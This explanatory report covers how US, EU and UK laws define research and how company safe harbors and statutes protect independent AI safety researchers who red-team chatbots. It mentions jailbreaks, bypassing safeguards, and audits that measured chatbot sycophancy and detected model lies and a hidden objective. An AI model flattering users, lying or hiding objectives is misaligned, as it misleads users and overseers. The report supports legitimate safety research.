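# Legal definitions of research and the exposure of independent AI safety researchers

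## What independent AI safety researchers do, and how laws define research

An independent AI safety researcher looks for dangerous or harmful behavior in an AI system without being employed, contracted or invited by the company that made it. Academics, nonprofits, journalists and people with no institutional affiliation do this work. Much of it involves acts that the law restricts for other reasons, such as sending a computer system requests that its owner forbids, getting past the encryption on a file, or holding information about identifiable people. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have added research exceptions to many of these rules, which remove or relax a legal duty when the activity counts as research.

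These exceptions don't share a definition of research, and most are older than the chatbots that safety researchers now study. Whether a project qualifies for one depends on the law in question and on details that a scientist might consider administrative, such as who pays her, which account she logged in with, and whether anyone reviewed her plan.

### Testing from outside

A third-party audit tests a model's behavior or safeguards from outside the company that built it. Auditors often use red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. Company staff see more of the system's internals, but according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers and users often observe behavior that may never come up in controlled tests.

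Researchers audit an AI model by querying it through an account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that this gives AI companies more control over their critics than earlier internet companies had. Anyone can use a search engine without logging in, and many social media posts are public, but the prominent AI models require an account and their answers to users are not public.

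*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is an audit that compares how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer the same questions on their ordinary websites and through the application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model directly. The researchers opened eleven new accounts and wrote a tool that queried the websites automatically. They asked every question five times and limited themselves to 150 queries in any three hours to respect the companies' limits and avoid triggering bot detectors. Collection ran from March to May 2026. On average, the models scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse on the website. When the team added the hidden instructions that the websites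 reportedly use to its API requests, the accuracy gap barely changed.

An auditor who wants to know what the public gets therefore has to test the website, but terms of service tend to prohibit this. Under OpenAI's *Education terms*, a user may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" or bypass safety mitigations, which is roughly what red teaming involves. OpenAI's *Business terms* bar extracting data by any method "other than as permitted through the APIs". Wang and colleagues warn that, because of such restrictions, others who repeat their audit may face legal or practical obstacles.

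AUDIT is a harder case, hypothetical but plausible. An unaffiliated researcher uses several accounts to send a chatbot 50,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The chatbot's terms forbid this. Some of the answers turn out to contain real people's data. At Wang and colleagues' pace, 50,000 prompts would take about six weeks of running day and night, which explains why she wants more than one account. Unlike them, she has no university backing, and her prompts ask for answers that the safeguards are meant to block. She also ends up with personal data on her disk, whereas their questions came from standard benchmarks and involved no sensitive or private data.

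### Looking inside

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model rather than what it outputs. A language model passes each input through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how each layer transforms its input.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including its activations and the ability to retrain it in custom ways. Even evaluators invited by companies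 often get only black-box access. Uninvited researchers get the commercial product, where safeguards can hide the model's capabilities and rate limits can prevent them from running enough queries for a statistically sound result.

How much does she lose? That depends on the question, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found when they trained small neural networks to play the auditor. They varied how far each network could see into the model under audit, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. Three tasks gave three different answers:

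- **Fairness.** The auditor had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than a view of the inside.
- **Manipulation.** The auditor had to catch a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Here inside access was decisive.
- **Lying.** The auditor had to tell lies from honest replies in four large language models. The first hidden layer it could see made the difference, and on kinds of lie that it had not met in training, more access did not always help.

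The fairness and manipulation results come from small models that the team built for the purpose, and the four language models all have downloadable weights, so the numbers can't be assumed to apply to a commercial chatbot. But the direction of the results agrees with an earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data found the objective that the experimenters had hidden in the model, while a team with only API access did not.

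Researchers can most easily study a model's internals if anyone can download its weights. Longpre and colleagues say this is one reason Meta's Llama models are popular among red teamers, who can run them on their own machines without an account that could be revoked. But researchers would often rather study the systems that millions of people use, and the companies behind those systems rarely offer deep access.

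Models that run on phones and laptops fall in between, because the weights are on the user's device even though the company may never have offered them to anyone. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examined 1,137 model files across six Apple platforms and found the weights stored without encryption. Other developers encrypt their models, and *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on protecting models inside apps, covers both encrypted and unencrypted models.

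In INTERNALS, the second invented case, the researcher from AUDIT wants to examine a model that ships in encrypted form inside a phone app. The file is already on her phone, but she cannot read it without getting past the encryption, and nobody has given her permission to do that.

### Collecting answers in bulk

Some research uses model outputs as its data. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had five chatbots score forty presidential actions and fifteen imagined reforms twice a day for thirty days. All 16,500 responses are public, including those from days when the companies changed their chat products. Publishing the responses lets other people check the analysis and preserves a record of behavior that may be gone after the next update.

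Other collections start from conversations that already exist. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations from links that users of five chatbot services had made public. The copied text includes both the users' messages and the models' answers.

Collecting and publishing text is technically the least demanding of the activities. It takes a script that fetches and saves the text, some storage, and a site to host the result. But it means copying text, usually in order to publish it, and both steps raise the question of other people's rights in that text. Even a government can face limits on what it may pass on. The French state runs a service where people compare chatbots, and *compar:IA* (2026) describes the resulting datasets. They carry the standard open license for French public data, but users may only analyze and evaluate the answers of proprietary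 models, not train on them.

In the last hypothetical case, OUTPUTS, a small nonprofit collects 200,000 chatbot answers and publishes them as a dataset. That size is not unusual, since ShareChat contains 660,293 conversation turns. It can matter a good deal whether the nonprofit used the API or the website, as OpenAI's terms show.

### Who, why and how

Laws define research by who does it, why, or how, and many use more than one of these criteria.

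A "who" test depends on affiliation. One European copyright exception, for example, covers universities, research institutes and similar bodies that operate on a nonprofit basis or under a public-interest mission. Such a test is easy to apply but disadvantages unaffiliated researchers. The researcher in AUDIT fails it however careful her work is, while the nonprofit in OUTPUTS might pass if research is its main activity.

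A "why" test looks at purpose. The US Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, which Longpre and colleagues reproduce, covers access to a computer only if the sole aim is to test for, investigate or fix a security flaw in good faith. The researcher must also use what she learns primarily to promote security or safety. She does not need a university post. Other purpose tests depend on whether the work is commercial, and European law is inconsistent on this. Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more* traces special treatment for scientific research in EU information law back to 1992 and finds no settled definition. A 2001 copyright directive refers to "non-commercial" scientific research, which implies that scientific research can also be commercial. The Data Governance Act of 2022 excludes work that a company does to improve its own products. When the European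 Commission proposed a definition for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, members of the European Parliament responded with 22 amendments, four of which would delete it.

A "how" test depends on whether the work follows a method, meets ethical standards and avoids harm. The Justice Department's definition is partly a test of this kind, since it requires researchers to design their testing to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has proposed a fuller version. Its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, a consultation draft from April 2026, list six signs of genuine research, including a systematic method, adherence to ethical standards, and results that others can check. A project that shows all six is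 presumed to be genuine research, while the people running any other project must show that it qualifies.

In principle, a test of conduct is the fairest to someone like the researcher in AUDIT, because she can pass it by working well. In practice, proof of good conduct tends to consist of things that universities supply, such as an ethics board and colleagues to review the plan, so the test can indirectly require affiliation. Independence, one of the EDPB's six signs, also calls for researchers with academic or scientific qualifications, although proven experience can replace a doctorate.

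Failing one of these tests removes one defense but does not make an act illegal. The ordinary rule still applies, and it may never have prohibited the act. The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that studies its online customers' purchases to plan its marketing. This is not scientific research under the GDPR, but the retailer can continue if it follows the same data protection rules as any other business, without the relief that scientists get.

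Passing one law's test for research helps only under that law. Even if a privacy regulator accepts that AUDIT is science, the chatbot company can still invoke its terms of service.

### Four sources of trouble

Researchers tend to talk about legal risk as a single thing. A guide for security researchers from the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024) defines it as any non-trivial risk of civil or criminal liability. That definition is sensible for lawyers, but it leaves out the loss of an account, which involves no liability, and groups together several risks that work differently.

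The state enforces criminal law through prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges, and a conviction can mean a fine or prison. The company can choose whether to complain to the police, but it cannot promise immunity from prosecution. Longpre and colleagues note that knowingly generating some content is illegal in certain jurisdictions. A research purpose may not excuse it.

In a civil suit, a company or person claims that the researcher violated a right the law protects against everyone, whether or not she agreed to anything. The plaintiff usually seeks money or a court order to stop. Hacking law is the best-known basis for such suits, but the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2020) also lists copyright, the rules on digital locks, electronic privacy law and trade secrets. The same act can lead to both a prosecution and a suit. If personal data are involved, a European regulator can also impose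 fines.

Breach of contract is also a matter for a civil court, if it goes to court at all, but the duty exists because the user accepted the terms of service, and it binds only those who did. Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. Whether breaking a website's terms can also amount to hacking is a separate question, though people often confuse the two.

A company can suspend a researcher's account without going to court or proving anything. Longpre and colleagues know of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended during public-interest research, and the terms they reviewed let companies close accounts without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. For a researcher whose other projects use the same account, losing it may do more harm than a legal threat.

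In AUDIT, the same 50,000 prompts could in principle lead to all of these. In INTERNALS, by contrast, the file is already on the phone, so closing an account would not remove it, and the encryption is what matters. In OUTPUTS, anyone who finds their own words or personal details in a public dataset can object to it, so the nonprofit may hear from people it never dealt with.

The remedies also cover different risks. A company can waive its own claims and leave researchers' accounts open, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or a stranger from suing because a model's answer included their address. If a legislature removes criminal and civil liability, the company can still close a researcher's account.

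Proposals for protecting independent researchers differ mainly in whom they rely on. Under one approach, companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow stated rules. CyberScoop has reported on a framework for such promises from HackerOne, a firm that runs reward programs for finding security flaws. A second approach would put protection in statute so that it doesn't depend on a company's goodwill and researchers could use it as a defense against prosecutors as well as companies. A third favors researchers who are chosen and supervised, like the evaluators in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), who would test within a scope agreed with the developer and could have legal protection as long as they stayed within it.

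## The case for company promises not to sue or ban researchers

The company behind the chatbot in AUDIT wrote most of the rules that the researcher breaks. It decides which accounts to close, and any lawsuit against her over the testing itself would probably come from it. Supporters of voluntary safe harbors conclude that the company can remove most of the threat without waiting for a legislature. Its promise can cover account bans as well as lawsuits.

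Longpre and 22 co-authors made the fullest version of this case in March 2024. They argue that terms of service don't stop people who want a chatbot's help with fraud, but may lead careful researchers to pick a safer topic. Honest researchers therefore stay away from some of the flaws that abusers exploit. Companies give selected researchers access, but applicants may never get an answer, and people with contacts at the company seem to do better. The impression that contacts help comes from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues, and they admit that this sample leaves out anyone who had already given up on such research.

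### Two promises, and what researchers owe in return

The proposal combines a legal safe harbor with a technical one. Under the legal safe harbor, the company would not threaten or bring legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its published rules for reporting flaws. In the model wording, the company declares their work "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law. It also gives up claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) for bypassing technical protections, and waives any terms of use that would forbid the research. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

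Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It could not restrict a project on the grounds that the findings might hurt its interests, and it would restore the accounts of researchers it suspended by mistake.

A promise not to ban researchers is harder to keep than a promise not to sue them, because the company has to recognize which users are doing research. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Several accounts sending thousands of harmful prompts would look the same to a company whether a researcher or a criminal had opened them.

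Longpre and colleagues offer two ways to tell good-faith researchers from people misusing the models. A university, nonprofit or public body could approve researchers in advance, let them use its API keys, and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for Meta's social media data. If companies won't let others help decide who qualifies, they could instead run an appeals process with published criteria, deadlines and reasons.

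The choice matters a good deal to a researcher without an affiliation. Advance approval by universities could bring back the "who" test in another form, and API keys would not let her test the public website, where models can behave differently than they do through the API. Anyone can appeal a ban, but only after the account is closed and the experiment has stopped.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company lists, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. Within those limits, they could investigate any behavior that the usage policy forbids, including the harmful answers the AUDIT researcher is looking for.

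If a flaw exposes other people's data, however, the researcher must stop testing, report the flaw at once and delete every copy of the data. This duty makes sense in ordinary security work, where a single leaked record proves that a database is open, but it would cause trouble for an audit that measures how often a model reveals personal details. The audit needs many answers containing such details, and somebody has to keep them long enough to check them.

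Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition is that the company not have sole discretion over who acted in good faith. Protection would depend on how the researcher acted, and she would have to be able to justify her actions afterward, in court if necessary. They also offer this test as an answer to the concern that safe harbors would protect abusers. Nobody gets immunity in advance, so a person who describes an attack as research can still lose protection once someone examines what happened.

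More than 350 people signed an open letter released along with the paper, according to Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*.

### Company policies then and now

Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in their 2024 paper. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and some of these came with legal promises. The promises covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into an account, but generally left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether research was done in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification of how they enforced their usage policies, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney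 also warned in its terms that if someone's knowing infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues interpreted this as an attempt to deter research on copyright.

Cohere, the seventh company, was more permissive. It allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks", though without an explicit legal promise, as the authors noted in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute. OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" before publication. This is probably the best evidence for the voluntary approach, because few legislatures act on a draft paper. But it is only one company, and the authors thought the new wording left some doubt about which activities it protected.

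A year later, little had changed overall. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

In March 2026, OpenAI widened the range of reports it accepts by opening a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers can formally report some safety findings through the program and may be rewarded for them. But the program doesn't settle what they may do to obtain those findings, and OpenAI's education terms prohibit bypassing safety mitigations.

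Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises no legal action over good-faith security research, but it excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", and the company decides who acted in good faith "in our sole determination". Anthropic's bug bounty on HackerOne also puts jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope. In both the policy and the bounty program, Anthropic asks people to email it their jailbreaks, with enough detail to reproduce them. A researcher who does so is sending Anthropic something it requested, but neither safe harbor clearly covers how she found it.

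Anthropic's usage rules don't close this gap. In a June 2026 version, the cybersecurity section exempts security research that the system's owner has authorized or that falls within an authorized bug bounty or disclosure policy, but Anthropic's own main programs exclude model testing. Alongside a proposed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic has launched a narrower HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat its Fable 5 model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. That program wouldn't cover research on sycophancy or racist answers.

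In 2024, Google and Meta had legal protections for security research but not for broader safety work. The 2024 comparison did not include xAI. Google and xAI have since accepted a European commitment on retaliation, discussed below, but Meta has not.

### One flaw, several companies

A researcher who is safe from lawsuits still needs somewhere to send her findings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up that Longpre also led, starts from the fact that a jailbreak for one company's model often works on others. A report to one developer can therefore leave the others exposed.

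The follow-up paper proposes a standard form for flaw reports, so that recipients can reproduce the problem and judge how urgent it is. It also proposes common rules for how researchers test and when they publish. Companies would run disclosure programs that cover safety flaws as well as security flaws and include a legal safe harbor. A coordination center would pass each report to the developers and other parties that the flaw affects.

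At present the researcher does that coordination herself. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it to each organization separately. If a prompt from AUDIT also works on four other chatbots, she has five sets of rules to read, only some of which may protect her. A coordination center could forward her report, but it could not give her permission on a company's behalf. The companies would have to adopt common terms to give her that permission.

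### HackerOne's standard promise

HackerOne published such terms on 20 January 2026 as its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a ready-made statement that any company with a HackerOne program can adopt. HackerOne compares standard safe harbors to Creative Commons licenses, which spared people from reading a new license for every photograph. It lists the 2025 paper among the recommendations that its safe harbor follows.

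HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* fits on a page. These are its main clauses:

| Subject | What the adopter promises | Limit in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | It treats good-faith AI research as authorized | Only on AI systems that it owns or controls, and only for research reported while its program is active |
| Terms of service | It lifts restrictions that could interfere with the research | "on a limited basis" |
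| Legal action | It will not sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections | The AI system must be in scope |
| Claims by others | It will make known that the researcher acted in good faith | Only if she asks, and only as far as it has the information |

HackerOne's definition of research is looser than the US Justice Department's. Testing need not be the researcher's sole aim, and HackerOne adds "unintended outcome" to the list of things a researcher may look for, so the definition covers a chatbot that flatters or insults people without any breach of security. It keeps the conditions on avoiding harm and using the findings for safety. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI. Cohen said that without it,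 the industry needed to lay the same groundwork that had earlier persuaded the department to accept good-faith hackers.

The statement gives examples of conduct that may fall outside good faith: withholding findings until someone pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, taking sensitive data, and reverse engineering or copying a system to build a competing product. Reverse engineering for other reasons is not on the list, so INTERNALS could qualify if the app's developer adopted the statement and put the app in scope. But if the developer had licensed the model from another company, it could not authorize research on that company's system. The nonprofit in OUTPUTS has a weaker claim because it is collecting answers for general use and may not be investigating any particular flaw.

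HackerOne's statement also omits half of the 2024 proposal. It does not require companies that adopt it to keep a researcher's account open or to hear an appeal. Waiving the terms of service removes one reason for closing an account, but a company may be able to close one without a reason.

The statement is also in some tension with the guide that HackerOne publishes with it. According to the guide, protection should apply by default, no company should decide alone whether research was in good faith, and nobody should remove protection retroactively. The statement has no procedure for disputes over good faith, and it covers only research that the researcher reports to the company, so someone who publishes without reporting first can't rely on it. Adopting a safe harbor also doesn't change what a program covers, according to the guide, so a company can display the badge while leaving its main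 chatbot out of scope.

It is unclear how many companies have adopted HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research. The launch announcement from HackerOne (2026) names none, although it lists Anthropic and the US Department of Defense as customers. New programs get HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research automatically but have to opt in to the AI one. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure program on the platform and moved reports to its bug bounty. The closed program's record marks the security safe harbor as adopted but has a blank field for the AI one. The blank field does not mean that Anthropic refused the AI safe harbor, but it gives researchers no commitment to rely on.

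HackerOne also appeals to companies' self-interest. Some privacy laws require companies to report data breaches and may treat authorized and unauthorized access differently. A company that has authorized research in advance can more easily argue that a researcher's access was not a breach.

### The European commitment not to retaliate

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code published in July 2025. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), includes a promise to researchers that covers both lawsuits and account bans.

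Under Measure 3.5, a signer gives "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to its most capable models on the market. They also get the version with the fewest safety measures and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The signer may skip this for a model that qualifies under the code as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. It may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find, provided that they meet five conditions:

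- They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company expressly permits it.
- They don't intentionally access or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they do come across such data, they collect only what they need, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They don't intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security.
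- They don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others.
- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

That last condition would give the company a veto over publication if it could write any procedure it liked. The code therefore bars it from delaying publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk. That is about six weeks, half the usual period in the 2024 proposal. Anthropic tells researchers in its disclosure policy to wait for written notice from the company and sets no deadline for giving it, although it describes this as coordination on timing and supports their right to publish.

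The code's rule on data is also more lenient toward auditors than the 2024 proposal. It lets an auditor who comes across user data keep what she needs for a while and continue testing.

Opening an account does not give the researcher in AUDIT any of this. The promise protects the evaluators the company gives access to under this measure, and the company publishes the criteria for choosing them. She could apply, but if the company turns her down, or if she tests without asking, Measure 3.5 does not prevent it from banning her. Elsewhere, the code mentions bug bounties and support for independent researchers, but only as examples of how a company might monitor its models.

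The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among its signers. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the promise. Meta is not listed. Companies may lawfully decline to sign because they can comply with the AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The commitment carries more weight than a promise on a web page would, because signers use the code to show the Commission that they obey the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

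### What a promise cannot reach

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic reserves the right to change its disclosure policy at any time, although the old version still covers flaws reported before a change. HackerOne makes withdrawal a little harder, because a program that has switched on the AI safe harbor has to ask its HackerOne representative to switch it off. Such rules mostly protect work already done, so they are less useful to someone planning a year-long study.

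Companies may also fail to keep their promises. In 2023 several AI developers pledged to the White House to make it easier for third parties to find and report flaws. Klyman and colleagues wrote a year later that few had followed through. This criticism comes from supporters of voluntary commitments, since Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre also helped write the 2024 proposal.

Third parties "are not bound" by HackerOne's statement, and the most an adopter offers is to confirm the researcher's good faith if one of them takes legal action. GitHub, the software-hosting company, goes further in its own bug bounty. Before it shares the substance of a report with an affected third party, it notifies the researcher and gets that party's commitment not to sue her. This works when the third party is a known supplier. In AUDIT, the third parties are strangers whose details appeared in a chatbot's answers,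 and nobody can get commitments from them because they don't yet know they are involved.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a company's permission also helps protect researchers from criminal hacking charges. The CFAA applies to people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the authorization they have. If the owner has authorized the research, a prosecutor who made no promise may still have no case. That is why the 2024 proposal, HackerOne and GitHub all have the company declare the research authorized, rather than only promise not to sue.

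Governments have started to recommend the same wording. On 15 July 2026, the US agencies CISA and NSA and cybersecurity agencies from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Japan published joint guidance on how software makers should work with security researchers. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, the agencies advise companies to assure researchers that good-faith work is authorized under anti-hacking laws, acknowledge reports within two or three business days, and drop confidentiality terms that would stop a researcher from ever publishing. This advice does not change the CFAA or the UK's Computer Misuse Act, but a researcher can show it to a company that has no safe harbor.

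The strength of this reply depends on how firm the permission is. If a company alone decides who acted in good faith, it can conclude after the experiment that its permission never applied, and the researcher learns only then that she may have lacked authorization. The dispute over sole discretion therefore affects her risk of criminal charges as well as lawsuits.

The company's permission protects researchers less outside hacking law. The company can waive its own DMCA claims over the encryption in INTERNALS, if it owns the model. But it can't consent for the writers whose text appears in the OUTPUTS dataset or the people whose personal data the AUDIT researcher now holds, and it can't make illegal content lawful to generate. Longpre and colleagues accept these limits. Their safe harbor covers civil claims by the company, and they recommend that governments issue guidance and, where appropriate,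 their own protections for red teaming that produces illegal content. They add that a guarantee against criminal charges may require a statute.

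## The case for a legal defense written into statute

A company has little reason to sue a researcher whose work it likes, whatever its terms of service say. The argument for legislation concerns researchers the company dislikes, perhaps because they have embarrassed it or because their findings could help someone sue it. A voluntary promise not to sue protects these researchers least, because the company decides what the promise covers and often whether they acted in good faith.

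Under a statutory defense, a court decides whether research meets the conditions for protection, both in lawsuits by companies and in criminal prosecutions. The conditions apply even to companies that never promised to protect researchers, and no company can change them by editing the policy on its website.

In their 2024 proposal for US legislation, Klyman and colleagues report that many company legal teams hesitate to offer a safe harbor that no law requires. Several companies indicated that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them. Researchers who study those companies' models therefore cannot expect a promise of protection before a law requires one.

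A skeptic could reply that prosecutors already leave honest researchers alone, as US Justice Department policy tells them to. Britain has an informal version of this restraint. In The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, a researcher describes entering a criminal's network during an investigation and then raising the legal problem with a senior police officer. The officer said not to worry, because the Crown Prosecution Service would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups answer that nobody can get professional insurance or instruct colleagues based on such a remark.

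On 29 June 2026, Latvian police opened criminal proceedings against the cybersecurity expert Elvis Strazdiņš after he publicly analyzed a breach at Latvijas Valsts meži, the state forestry company, according to *Policy Pulse*. The case shows that public security work can lead to a criminal investigation, but a research defense might not have prevented this one. A defense to unauthorized access helps only if that is the suspected offense, and people generally plead a defense after an investigation has begun.

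### Britain's hacking offense

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has no research defense. Section 1 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows that it is. Access is unauthorized when the person neither has the right to control access nor has consent from someone who does. The prosecutor need not show that the person meant harm, damaged anything or took anything. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

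RUSI, a British defense think tank, says the Act does not distinguish between attackers and defenders. It adds that fewer than one in two hundred people in the country were online when Parliament passed the Act.

In AUDIT, the chatbot company gave the researcher her accounts, so it consented to some kind of access. A prosecutor could argue that this consent did not cover extra accounts or prompts that the terms forbid. She could answer that an account exists to let people ask questions, and that the terms regulate what she asks, not whether she may enter. If she is right, she has committed no offense and needs no defense. Otherwise, her careful method and public purpose are not a defense, though they may persuade a prosecutor to drop the case or a judge to be lenient.

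Members of Parliament have tried for years to change this. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, opposed a defense that two members of the House of Lords had proposed, according to Computing's *Government rejects latest bid to reform UK’s outdated Computer Misuse Act*. But in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defense for researchers who meet "certain safeguards". The King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out the government's legislative program, announced plans to amend the Act.

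The safeguards turned out to be extensive. People briefed on the plan told The Record that:

- the defense would cover only the scanning of systems that face the internet;
- a researcher would have to stop the moment she identified a vulnerability, before confirming that it was real or how serious it was;
- she would have to run the tests herself and could not direct other people to do so;
- she would have to be a British national with an accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, the body that awards chartered status in the profession.

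The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal.

Critics say the plan would protect about 300 of 69,600 practitioners, or 0.4 percent, but these figures don't show what share of researchers it would protect. The Record got the figure of 300 from people who had heard it from government officials. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* estimates that 2,603 British cybersecurity firms employ the equivalent of 69,600 full-time staff in cyber-related roles. That total leaves out academics, hobbyists and the security staff of banks and hospitals, and it presumably includes many people who never test anyone else's system. The number of accredited people could also grow if accreditation brought a legal benefit.

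The plan would not help the researcher in AUDIT even if it accredited many more people, because sending prompts to a chatbot is not scanning in the usual sense. If a court did treat it as scanning, and treated a harmful answer as a vulnerability, she would have to stop at the first harmful answer and could not learn how often the safeguards fail. Her script might also be a problem, because the plan did not specify whether tests run by an AI agent would count as conducted by the accredited person herself.

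A separate proposal, Amendment 164 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would only require ministers to report within twelve months on whether section 1 needs a defense for good-faith security researchers, vulnerability testers and people who gather intelligence on threats. Ministers would have to consider how other countries handle the matter. The amendment's four sponsors in the House of Lords are a Liberal Democrat, two Conservatives and a member of no party.

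Attempts to attach such a review to this bill have a poor record. Two members of the House of Commons proposed reviews in February 2026 but withdrew them after ministers gave assurances, according to *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*, from CyberUp, an industry campaign to reform the Act. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists another review clause, for the Commons report stage. Amendment 164, which would give researchers a report rather than a defense even if it passed, was so far down the Lords committee's list that the committee did not reach it in its sittings on 1 and 3 September, *Policy Pulse* found. The committee had one more sitting scheduled, on 9 September, and the sponsors could also try again at the Lords report stage. The government was still amending the bill on 19 October,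 according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, but its new text dealt with how AI security incidents occur.

### Four other European texts

Latvia's Ministry of Defence published a draft on 29 July 2026 that would add a research permission to the country's National Cyber Security Law. Under the proposed Article 39(1), a person may access data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery". Their actions must be necessary to identify, verify and report the flaw, and must not put a disproportionate burden on the system or endanger its security, data or continued operation. The permission covers only systems run by organizations the law regulates, which are providers of essential and important services and operators of critical digital infrastructure.

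Belgium already has such a rule, now in its 2024 cybersecurity law. It protects people who report a vulnerability if they had no intent to defraud or harm, did no more than was necessary and proportionate, and reported promptly to the affected organization and the national cybersecurity center. They may not publish details of the vulnerability without the center's agreement.

Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025 through Decree-Law 125/2025. To qualify, a researcher must aim only to find vulnerabilities she did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. She may not seek any profit beyond her normal pay. The decree bans techniques including phishing, password theft and attacks that overload a system. Within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed, she must delete any data she obtained.

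Germany's justice ministry drafted an exemption in November 2024, just before the governing coalition collapsed, but it did not become law. The draft would have amended section 202a of the criminal code, which punishes people who gain access to protected data without permission. Access would not have counted as unauthorized if the person intended to find a security gap and report it to someone responsible for the system or to the federal cybersecurity agency, and the access was necessary to find the gap.

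| Text | Whom it protects | Purpose it requires | Intent or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK plan, as reported in May 2026 | Accredited British nationals | Scanning for vulnerabilities | Neither; it limits the permitted acts |
| Latvia, 2026 draft | Anyone, but only on regulated systems | Finding, verifying and reporting a vulnerability | Mainly outcome |
| Belgium, 2024 law | Anyone | Reporting a vulnerability | Intent, with limits on conduct |
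| Portugal, 2025 law | Anyone | Only finding vulnerabilities and improving security | Both |
| Germany, 2024 draft | Anyone | Finding a security gap and reporting it | Intent, with a necessity test |

### Whom the defense protects

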